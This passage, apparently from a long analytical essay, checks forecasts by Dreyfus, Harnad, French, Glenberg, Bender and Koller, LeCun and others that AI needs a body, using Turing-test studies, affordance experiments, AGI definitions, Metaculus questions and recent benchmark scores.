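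The study included ELIZA to check whether the participants could detect a machine at all. They usually could, but they mistook it for a person in 23 per cent of its games, which is a lot for a program from the 1960s. If some participants had guessed and the others had always recognised ELIZA, 46 per cent of those games would have been guesses. Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent, because it would move the figure towards 50 per cent. The ELIZA result does suggest that many of the participants were not very demanding interrogators.

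The persona prompt made a great difference. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. This limitation is a reason not to call the unprompted models successful, but it doesn't support the forecasts that a machine would need a body, because a prompt is only more text and gives the model no experience of the world.

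LLaMa-3.1-405B takes only text, so it provides cleaner evidence about disembodied machines than GPT-4.5, which also accepts images. It scored lower than GPT-4.5 but still passed.

A peer-reviewed version of the study, published in May 2026, adds a replication with 15-minute conversations. UC San Diego reports that nearly 500 people took part across the experiments and that models passed at both conversation lengths. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online group, possibly because they could ask their partners about the campus and other shared experiences. Bergen says in *AI systems achieve 50% pass rate in standard three-party Turing test* that three systems reached at least 50 per cent with suitable prompts. The third is presumably GPT-5, which Particle.news lists as part of the longer replication.

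### What a short conversation can settle

Dreyfus's forecast is the easiest of the three to test this way. He set no minimum length for a conversation, and he doubted that conversation in ordinary language would be "even approached" with the techniques he knew. Five minutes are enough to show that a machine has at least approached it. But the machines that did so learned from data, and ELIZA, the only program in the experiment with hand-written rules, did badly. Its score only weakly supports his forecast, because ELIZA was never the best that such programming could do. Decades of work on hand-written language programs support it better, because they produced nothing comparable to a language model.

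A five- or fifteen-minute test cannot settle Harnad's conjecture, which concerns a lifelong pen-pal. Such a machine would have to remember what it wrote years ago, keep its life story consistent and avoid detection by people who know the usual signs of a machine. Jones and Bergen found in 2024 that participants who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting them. Present models might well fail under such conditions. Their failure would not show that Harnad was right, since it could result from poor memory or an odd style, which have little to do with robotic abilities. The short tests still count somewhat against him, because he doubted that hearsay would be enough for coherent talk about objects, and models have since produced a good deal of such talk from hearsay alone.

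A short test could settle French's claim if the interrogator prepared the questions in advance, because one message can contain dozens of subcognitive questions. Jones and Bergen's participants asked whatever they liked and had no profile of human answers for comparison. The undergraduates' use of campus knowledge resembles French's method a little, but it tests for having lived in a particular place rather than for having a body. A proper trial would use new questions, a large human sample and a text-only model with a persona prompt. Researchers have come close to part of this by comparing models' ratings of sensory words with people's, but they were not trying to unmask a machine in conversation.

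Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since models can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people and won in these experiments partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make. French made a similar argument in 2000, saying that the test detects a human way of life rather than intelligence in general. So the experiments support French's view of the test, but they make his forecast look weaker.

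### Harnad on ChatGPT

Harnad has since discussed language models directly in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which he wrote as a dialogue with GPT-4. He admits that nobody can honestly claim to be unsurprised by what ChatGPT can do. He still denies that it understands, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding and doesn't feel anything, whereas understanding a sentence feels like something to a person. But he adds that we don't understand how ChatGPT does what it does.

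He offers some "hunches" about this, mainly that language itself contains helpful constraints that become apparent only in the enormous quantities of text these models learn from. One is that a model can rely on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text. He also mentions the circularity of verbal definitions and the way producing and understanding language mirror each other. Sentences may resemble the things they describe, in a way that shows up only at this scale. Neural networks may develop a counterpart of categorical perception, the human tendency to see things from different categories as more different than things from the same one. Finally, he refers, with a "perhaps", to a conjecture by the linguist Noam Chomsky about the laws of thought.

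The model has no contact with the world under any of these hunches, and Harnad presents them as closely linked to what it lacks. They explain a result that is already known, so they can't be credited as forecasts. Some could lead to new forecasts, though. For example, if the constraints appear only at a very large scale, models trained on much less text should lack the corresponding abilities, and researchers could check that.

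### Verdicts

As of October 2026, the claims stand as follows.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Dreyfus: only an embodied being can recognise speech and other complex patterns flexibly (literal reading) | Failed |
| Dreyfus: computers that work by explicitly programmed rules will not converse in ordinary language (charitable reading) | Held |
| Harnad: passing T2 for a lifetime may require robotic capacity | Still open |
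| Harnad: a machine that passes only T2 would not understand what it says | Not scorable |
| French: only something that has lived as humans do can pass a rigorous written test | Still open |

Dreyfus's defenders could object to the first verdict that he was describing how people recognise things, and that a machine might get the same result another way. He allowed for this in places, but he also inferred from his account that further progress on dictation was unlikely, and that inference has failed. The charitable reading rests on his repeated references to "heuristically programmed" computers and to the techniques of his time. The verdict on that reading is provisional, because someone could still write a good conversational program by hand, though hardly anyone is trying.

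The verdict on Harnad is open largely because his standard requires a machine to pass for a lifetime, and no language model has existed that long. He stated this standard clearly beforehand, so it would be unfair to drop it now that shorter tests have become easy. He also hedged his forecast with the word "may", so a machine that passed would count only slightly against him. French, by contrast, called the chances of any machine passing "virtually non-existent", so a single text-only model that passed his own procedure would refute him.

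## Forecasts about words for the physical world

Several forecasters published questions they expected a machine without a body to get wrong. Most are about what people can do with ordinary objects. These forecasts are unusually easy to check, since anyone can put the same questions to a newer model. As with French's questions, though, new questions of the same kind are better evidence than the originals, which may be in a model's training data.

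### The newspaper and the matchbook

An affordance is a use that an object offers to a particular body. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. Glenberg and Robertson (2000) argued in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* that people understand a sentence by working out whether the affordances of the things it mentions fit together. They expected programs with only word statistics to fail at this.

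Their main target was Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a leading program of the day. LSA starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each of tens of thousands of passages. It compresses the table until a few hundred numbers represent each word, and words from similar passages end up with similar numbers. The similarity of two words a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers:

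cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) represents each word as a list of numbers and compares two words by the cosine between their lists. With only two numbers per word, (2, 1) and (4, 2) have a cosine of 1, the maximum, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. LSA represents a sentence by the average of its words' lists. It did about as well as non-native speakers on the synonym questions in a standard English test, and its supporters drew large conclusions from such results. *Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a disembodied learning machine, acquires human word meaning* (1999) offers the program as a counterexample to the idea that human-like knowledge requires a human body.

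Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios in which a character uses an object in a way readers had probably never seen. In one, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and has to cover his face, but he can't afford a scarf. Depending on the ending, he buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask. Twenty-four students rated how sensible each ending was, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

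| Type of ending | Mike's purchase | Average LSA cosine between the object and the key word (here "face") | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but sensible | Newspaper | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Senseless | Matchbook | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Usual | Ski mask | 0.25 | 6.10 |

The averages cover all 18 scenarios, and the ratings come from the students who judged sensibility first. People easily separated the sensible endings from the senseless ones, and LSA did not. However, Glenberg and Robertson had built the sentences so that LSA would score both kinds the same. The experiment therefore shows that people use information LSA lacked, but it can't show how often LSA would fail on sentences that weren't built this way.

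In another experiment, the researchers turned nouns into verbs, such as "to magazine" a fly. When the story made the action possible, 42 students rated the sentences with newly coined verbs at 4.12 on average and paraphrased 96 per cent of them correctly. When the story made it impossible, the figures were 2.06 and 32 per cent. Across all the sentences with a possible action, LSA's scores tended to be lower where the human ratings were higher, with a correlation of −0.55.

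Glenberg and Robertson also argued that no program of this kind could succeed, because its symbols are arbitrary. Nothing about the numbers for "newspaper" resembles a newspaper. They considered four ways such a program might judge whether a matchbook can shield a face. It can't fit the two shapes together, because symbols have no shape. If it generates an image from stored details, it is relying on the image rather than the symbols. If it reasons from stored facts, it will eventually connect almost anything, since a matchbook is cardboard, and a recycling plant can turn cardboard into newsprint, which can cover a face. And if it weighs many facts statistically, the weights will mislead it in odd cases. For example, breaking a pencil ruins it, and ramming half of it through a tennis ball ruins the ball, but the result is a usable spinner for a board game.

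They concluded that ungrounded symbols "cannot, in principle, capture the meaning of novel situations". By itself, that is a claim about understanding. But the four-part argument is about whether a symbol system can tell sensible combinations from nonsense, and we can settle that by looking at a machine's answers.

Glenberg later made a different argument against the statistical approach. In *Constraint on covariation*, he and Mehta argue that words occur together because of what they mean, so the pattern of occurrence can't be what makes them meaningful. This may well be right, but it doesn't limit what a program can learn from the pattern. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though the thermometer doesn't cause it.

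### The original scenarios on newer models

Neural networks improved on LSA only gradually. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) collected more than 200,000 human judgements and concluded that the language models of the time learned only associations that people had explicitly written down. Such a model could learn that people sweep with brooms, but it would have trouble with a use nobody had mentioned.

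*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested three language models on Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios. It measured each model's surprisal at the object, which is the prediction error used in training, −log p, calculated in base 2. Surprisal did not differ reliably between sensible and senseless objects for BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier models. For GPT-3, which was much larger and had learned only from text, it was significantly higher for the senseless objects.

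The team also collected new ratings from 123 students. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 per cent of the variation in how they rated the endings, while the experimenters' own labelling of each ending as sensible or senseless explained 34 per cent. Jones and colleagues concluded that people use something beyond word statistics. They noted that, besides a body, the models lacked innate concepts, deliberate reasoning and a workspace for intermediate results, any of which could explain the gap equally well. They expected more powerful models to keep narrowing the gap.

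Surprisal may also underrate a model, because it measures how expected a word is, and a newspaper can work as a mask and still be an unexpected thing to buy. Even so, GPT-3's result weakens the argument that such a system could not succeed in principle. The objection to statistical weights depended on the weights staying the same when the situation changes. LSA gave each word the same numbers in every context, but a transformer recalculates them from the surrounding words.

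Jones and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which two researchers added people's ratings of the perceptual features of objects to word statistics. With both kinds of data, the program ranked the three endings of these same scenarios as people did, so LSA probably lacked perceptual information. But the program received that information as numbers supplied by people, which suggests that a system can use it without having a body.

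After GPT-4 appeared, one researcher from each of the two teams co-wrote an article for The Conversation. They reported that GPT-3 had chosen a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper wrapper for covering one's hair. GPT-4 got all three right. They suggested that its training data might have included the questions, or that its greater size or training on images might have helped. But GPT-4 got a new question wrong. When they asked whether a cup or a lightbulb would hold water better with its bottom cut off, it chose the cup, which would be open at both ends.

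The article in The Conversation contains both kinds of forecast. It argues that models without bodies "cannot determine, on their own" which objects are foldable or what other affordances they have, and can only fake an answer if something similar appeared in their training text. This is a claim about capability, but "something similar" is so vague that it could explain away nearly any success. The article also expresses doubt that a language model will ever understand language as people do without a humanlike body, senses, purposes and way of life, which correct answers about objects such as thermoses would not refute.

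### Replacing a tool with something unsuitable

Writing new scenarios is a better test than repeating the old ones. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) uses 20 new tasks in which the usual tool is missing and one of four objects can replace it. The right object is not normally associated with the job, but two of the wrong ones are. For hammering a nail, the choices include a saucepan, which would work, and a screwdriver and a saw, which belong in the same toolbox as the hammer. A model that relied on which words usually go together would choose wrongly.

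In the first experiment, 100 people averaged just under 86 per cent. GPT-4o scored about 12 points lower when it had to name an object without explanation, but 85 per cent when the researchers told it to evaluate each object before choosing. Reasoning in writing closed almost all of the gap, so the model's lack of a body did not cause it.

The second experiment had 296 participants and added two harder versions, one with nine objects to choose from and one with pictures instead of the objects' names. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would give 25 per cent with four choices and 11 per cent with nine.

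| | Four objects, in words | Nine objects, in words | Four objects, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o, told to evaluate each object | 86.0 | Not tested | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | Not tested |

The older models often mentioned the right property but failed to apply it. GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap as a way to carry water because such caps keep water out. GPT-4o pointed out that a waterproof cap turned upside down makes a small pouch.

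GPT-4o had also learned from pictures, but the table gives some reason to doubt a defender of embodiment who credits them with the improvement. Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and it did barely better than GPT-3.5, which takes only text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 28 points when pictures replaced the words, so its knowledge of objects was easier to use in verbal form. These comparisons are not controlled, because the models differ in size and much else, but they agree with the experiments on training with and without images, which found that images brought little benefit for text.

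The models' failure on one task does look as if it comes from a lack of experience. The task was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the right answer was a ruler. Eighty per cent of the human participants chose it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both did very badly, usually because they rejected the ruler as too blunt and chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that someone may need to have handled such things to know that a thin, hard edge will go through soft food. This fits the earlier prediction that a text-only model should be weak on what people seldom put into words. But this is only one task, and few of the participants can have cut a cucumber with a ruler either. They presumably imagined it, and 65 per cent of the participants in the first experiment said they had solved the tasks by visualising. A model might lack that ability because it has no body, or because nobody has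 trained it to simulate events.

### Guessing a use from material and shape

A model may identify a knife's use simply by remembering that knives cut. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, tried to exclude memory by hiding the object. The model is given eight possible uses, such as piercing or conducting heat, only one of which applies to the hidden object. It may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, then must choose a use. The benchmark has 1,009 such games, and random guessing would be right in 12.5 per cent of them.

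Five people who played a 30 per cent sample of the games succeeded in 64.2 per cent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 15 models, succeeded in 45.9 per cent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 41.3 per cent and GPT-5 in 35.5 per cent. Most of the smaller models did about as well as a program that asked the same 20 questions every time, which succeeded in 24.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models, so the gap between people and models may be smaller now.

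The researchers looked for the cause by measuring how much each answer told the model. If b(a) is the probability of use a before a question and b′(a) the probability after the answer, the information gained is

Σ b′(a) log₂ [ b′(a) / b(a) ]

If all eight uses are equally likely and an answer leaves four, again equally likely, each of the four contributes ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛) = ¼. The gain is therefore one bit, and three such answers would identify the use. The models' first few questions were fairly informative, but the gain from questions after the fifth fell towards zero.

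This looks more like a weakness in planning questions than ignorance of objects. The researchers also tested a simple program that had a list of typical objects for each use and always asked the question that would most reduce its uncertainty. It had no body, and it did better than any of the language models, succeeding in 51.2 per cent of games with fewer than five questions on average. In some games a model had already learned enough to pick the right use, but it either kept asking until its turns ran out or guessed wrong.

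Written advice also helped in some games. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write rules for many uses, based on databases of common knowledge, and gave the matching rules to the players. Success rose by 17.7 points on average where a rule covered the right use, but fell by 25 points where only wrong uses had rules, because those rules drew the models towards irrelevant properties. If a sentence can give a model what it needs to recognise that an object can pierce things, the model didn't strictly need to have handled sharp objects.

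When the researchers named the object and asked for its use, the models they tried scored between 54.6 and 75.6 per cent. They treat the difference between these scores and the hidden-object score as evidence that models depend on memory. Memory probably explains part of the difference, but a name also reveals all of the object's properties at once, whereas a player of the game has to discover them one at a time. The hidden-object score therefore combines knowledge of materials with skill at the game, and only the knowledge has much to do with whether artificial general intelligence needs a body.

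### The octopus and its bear

The best-known recent argument about text and meaning is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics, and after a while it can predict how one of the islanders will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place in the conversation.

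The octopus handles everyday chat well, but the remaining islander then invents a coconut catapult. She sends detailed building instructions and asks how it worked for her friend and how she could improve it. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not give a useful answer in either case, because it has no idea what coconuts, ropes or bears are. At best it could send a vague, common reply.

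The story illustrates the general claim that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, and a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Under those definitions, the claim is an understanding claim. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the octopus "illustrative, not diagnostic", meaning that the story explains the claim but doesn't test it.

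But in the paper's appendix, Bender and Koller did test GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on prompts about the bear attack and some simple arithmetic, and it did badly on both. They wrote that completing "Three plus five equals" was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model). That forecast failed almost at once. GPT-3, which came out in the same year and had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers with few errors. It fits their definition of a language model better than current systems do, because developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers.

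The bear example is harder to judge. In the story, the octopus has read only the messages of two people who presumably never discussed weapons. A language model has read an enormous amount about bears, sticks and rope, so its success doesn't contradict the story. Nobody has run a fair test of the story's version, and a person might not pass it either, since a child who had never heard of bears would be little help. Bender and Koller used the example as a forecast about real language models when they gave the prompt to GPT-2, and that forecast has done badly. Models now give usable advice about bears, and on the tool-replacement tasks, the better ones can improvise with objects in ways that their training text is unlikely to have described.

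In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made the more general case that successful communication "relies on a shared experience of the world", which makes utterances meaningful. They set out five levels of experience that a system might learn language from: a limited collection of text, the text of the whole internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. They admitted that training on text had been incredibly effective, and mainly wanted researchers to work on the physical and social levels too. This is a claim about meaning and advice about research, and it would become a forecast only if someone named a task for each level that no system from a lower level could do.

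### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did name such a task. In a January 2022 interview, he observed that if you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this because it is so obvious, and concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. His claim is one of the easiest in the debate to test, because it concerns only performance and makes no allowance for future progress.

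Its premise has some support. Jones and colleagues mention research on reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what everyone can see. But a model may still be able to infer a fact that nobody states. People may never write down the rule about tables, but they write that someone bumped a table and spilled the coffee, or that the movers cleared a desk before they carried it out. A model that has to predict thousands of such passages will do better if it learns the regularity behind them.

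Language models now answer LeCun's question correctly. They may have read the answer, since the question is so well known, but they also answer correctly when someone changes the table to a sledge or a tray and the object to something unlikely. LeCun's forecast was about whether the information could be learned from text, and a model that applies it correctly to new cases has learned it in the relevant sense, even if the model only produces the right sentence and has no expectations about real tables.

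### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

The tests so far cover facts and uses. Researchers can also look for missing experience by asking how strongly a word is connected with each sense and part of the body. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms contain people's ratings of these connections for about 40,000 English words. The ratings cover six kinds of perception, including touch, smell and awareness of the inside of the body, and actions with five body parts, including the hand and the foot.

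Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, gave language models the same instructions as the human raters and compared the results. He concluded that the models struggle with this task. The abstract gives no correlations, so it doesn't show how far the models fell short or whether they did worse on movement than on sight.

Even a large gap would not show its own cause. Pictures should help a model with visual ratings but not with smell, and a robot arm would help with neither smell nor taste. A poor rating for "cinnamon" would therefore be better evidence that the model lacks a particular sensor than that it lacks a body that moves. Models may also use a rating scale differently from people. Hollander suggests training models further on sensorimotor data. If those data were ratings and the training closed the gap, that would show again, as the 2012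 experiment did, that numbers from other people can make up for missing perception.

### The walker made of dots

In April 2026 *Neuron* published a paper in which Akila Kadambi and colleagues from the University of Southern California (USC), the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google DeepMind attribute several failures of current AI to the lack of a body. McNulty (2026) describes their main example in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, an article for USC. People who see a cluster of moving dots placed on a walking person immediately recognise the walk. Multimodal models often don't, and may call the dots a constellation.

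This failure is real, and surprising in systems that can describe a complicated photograph. But it is a failure of visual perception, and a text-only model couldn't attempt the task. In a single frame, the dots could reasonably be called a constellation, so a model could make this mistake just because it handles motion poorly. Engineers have long trained ordinary neural networks, which have never walked, to recognise actions from the moving positions of people's joints. People may recognise the walker so easily because they have bodies, but a body isn't the only way to do it.

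Kadambi's other example is a dinner guest who asks where the salt is. A person works out what the guest wants, where everyone is sitting and how to reach for the salt, while a model, in her account, looks for the most probable answer. The example describes how the two might work but doesn't identify a question that the model would get wrong.

The paper's proposal is also milder than the headline suggests. It distinguishes contact with the outside world from "internal embodiment", the body's constant monitoring and regulation of its own state. According to the paper, a machine with some equivalent, such as internal signals for uncertainty and resource use, would reason better about space, actions and other people, and would more often say that it doesn't know. The paper says this equivalent need not copy human biology, and engineers could presumably build it in software, so the paper, as McNulty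 reports it, does not support Brooks's demand for physical sensors and actuators. Whether such signals would help is an open question, but researchers could test it by training two otherwise identical models, one with the signals and one without.

### Verdicts

The verdicts below are as of October 2026.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Glenberg and Robertson: ungrounded symbols cannot, in principle, separate sensible from senseless new uses of objects | Failed |
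| The Conversation: a model without a body cannot work out unfamiliar affordances, and new examples will continue to trip it up | Partly held |
| The Conversation: a model without a humanlike body will not understand language as people do | Not scorable |
| Bender and Koller: a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning | Not scorable |
| Bender and Koller: no pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Failed |
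| Bender and Koller: the octopus could not give useful answers about the catapult or the bear (as told, with only the islanders' messages to learn from) | Still open |
| Bender and Koller: the same, applied to language models trained on very large amounts of text | Failed |
| Bisk and colleagues: utterances are meaningful because of a shared experience of the world | Not scorable |
| LeCun: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table it rests on | Failed |
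| Kadambi and colleagues: AI needs an equivalent of the body's internal states to reason well about space, actions and people | Still open |

The first verdict depends on how much weight one gives to GPT-3, the only text-only model here that had some success with the original scenarios. It matched people poorly, and GPT-4o, which came close to them on new tasks, had also been trained on pictures. But the claim was that success is impossible in principle, and GPT-3 drew the distinction better than chance on sentences that the experimenters had designed so that word statistics would not help. Glenberg and Robertson's theory of how people understand sentences could still be entirely correct, even if machines reach the same answers in another way.

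The article in The Conversation wrongly predicted that models without bodies couldn't work out new uses for objects, but it correctly predicted that people would keep finding examples these models fail on, such as the ruler and the cucumber.

The claims about meaning remain unresolved. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that language models learn from text what people do with chairs and glasses of water, but treats it as an open question whether such things mean anything to the models.

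## The central forecast: general intelligence without a body

The forecasts about conversation and everyday objects were narrower versions of a bolder one, that no system without a body would ever reach general intelligence. How that forecast has done depends on whether machines without bodies have become widely competent and whether that competence amounts to general intelligence. People often confuse these two questions, but someone can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, as some prominent sceptics nearly do.

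### Three kinds of definition

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is younger than many of the forecasts. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Researchers have since proposed many other definitions. To judge whether AGI needs a body, it is most useful to sort them by the tasks they require.

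Breadth definitions require competence across a wide range of mental tasks. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI from 2001, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which doesn't require a robot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig applied a generous standard in 2023, arguing that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss and do so many different things. Morris and colleagues reply that a model must also do them well, so unreliable code or mathematics isn't good enough. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* sets a strict standard, requiring an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and criticises businesses for using a much lower one when they announce that AGI is near.

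Occupational definitions of AGI are based on whether a system could do people's jobs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Much of that work is physical, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021 and infer that the company meant something narrower. Mustafa Suleyman's "modern Turing test" applies the same idea on a smaller scale, giving a machine $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. For the embodiment debate, the useful definition excludes manual jobs and requires a system to match skilled people in the rest.

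Other definitions include physical work. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test of AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) defines embodied AGI by human-like interaction and human-level proficiency at open-ended tasks in the real world. The forum post *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* holds that a completely digital system trained on vision and language isn't AGI.

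*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the choice to include or exclude physical tasks value-laden, since excluding them ranks mental work above manual work. That seems right, but it doesn't help score the forecast. If general intelligence includes cooking, a machine without a body lacks it by definition. The forecasters made a more interesting claim, that a machine would need a body to learn to reason, talk and know things. Morris and colleagues separate the two ideas. They don't require physical tasks for AGI, but they allow that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge for some mental tasks.

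### How the published scales rate current systems

Morris and colleagues grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of non-physical tasks they can do. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent writers. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at "Emerging AGI", where performance is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the rating as competent narrow AI, but Morris and colleagues judged the systems competent only at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs.

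*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten areas of ability taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on about a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
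|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, ten were for seeing and hearing, ten for storing new memories, and 23 for the other areas. None was for physical action, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Given that aim, it is a little odd that sight and hearing make up a fifth of the total. A text-only model would score below 80, because it would also lose points on the visual and auditory memory tasks. A well-educated blind adult would lose most of the points for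 vision, which is a reason to doubt that general intelligence requires all ten areas.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with setting the ten areas in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop one where a system does badly. It also notes that covering many areas is different from coping with new conditions, and that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

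*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the use of an average, which lets strength in one area make up for a total lack of another. One alternative is the geometric mean,

(a₁ × a₂ × … × a₁₀)^(1/10)

where each a is the fraction of an area's points that the system earned. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero, because one of the ten fractions is zero. With a single point for storing memories it would jump to about 0.49, while the ordinary average would only move from 0.57 to 0.58. So the ordinary average hardly registers a missing faculty, and the geometric mean can exaggerate one. Neither number says how far a system is from general intelligence in any absolute sense.

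The score of 57 is also out of date. In August 2026, the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although developers had released much stronger models.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a more thorough method in Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They list ten mental faculties and want to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, using private, independently checked tests. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample. The list includes motor control, "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators", as one of several ways of producing output. The researchers say a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they make no such allowance for motor control. Three of the people behind the 2023 levels, including Legg, also worked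 on this list, so even within one company the place of the body in AGI isn't settled.

| Definition | Standard | Physical ability | Latest published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not required | Not reached (September 2023) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult in ten areas | Not required, but sight and hearing count | 57 out of 100 (GPT-5, 2025) |
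| Burnell and colleagues | Comparison with adults on ten faculties | Motor control listed as one ability | None |
| Wang and Sun | Human-level at open-ended real-world tasks | Required | Between levels 1 and 2 of 5 (May 2025) |

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. Two of its questions ask when AGI will arrive, and people often quote the forecast dates without the criteria for what counts as AGI.

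The easier question is about "weakly general AI". The Decoder reports that a single system must have all the required skills. These include solving the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance test) from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system has to process images but doesn't need a robot. At the time of the report, forecasters expected such a system by January 2026.

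That date passed without a positive answer. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, with only the Atari game remaining, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the three to different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires one system to meet all four. It also limits how many SAT exams the training data may contain, which outsiders can hardly check. The question could therefore stay open long after some system has the abilities it was meant to test.

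The later-dated question, about the "first general AI system", does require robotic ability. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, begins with a two-hour Turing test in which hostile judges can send text, images and sound. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists robotics, a broad knowledge test and a set of programming problems among the other benchmarks. For the robotics benchmark, the system must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when given suitable actuators.

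Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave estimates on 26 July 2026 of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The harder question also has a much stricter Turing test and more demanding academic criteria, so the gap of about four years can't be attributed to robotics alone. The October 2032 estimate has been fairly stable, since a Longterm Wiki copy of the page from March 2026 gives September 2032.

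A machine could meet every intellectual criterion of the harder question and still fail because it couldn't build the car. The claim that AGI had not arrived without a body would then be correct under Metaculus's rules, but only because the rules require physical work. A system that learned everything without a body and received its actuators afterwards could still meet the criterion.

### Mathematics, games and computer work

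The newest results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Like other leading models, it isn't text-only.

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its Tier 4 problems are research-level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98 per cent. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a corrected set of problems in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected tier has 43 problems, so 98 per cent presumably means all but one.

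ARC-AGI-3 tests how a system learns by acting. It puts the player into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the aim, which the player has to discover by experimenting. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It got 99.9 per cent only with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

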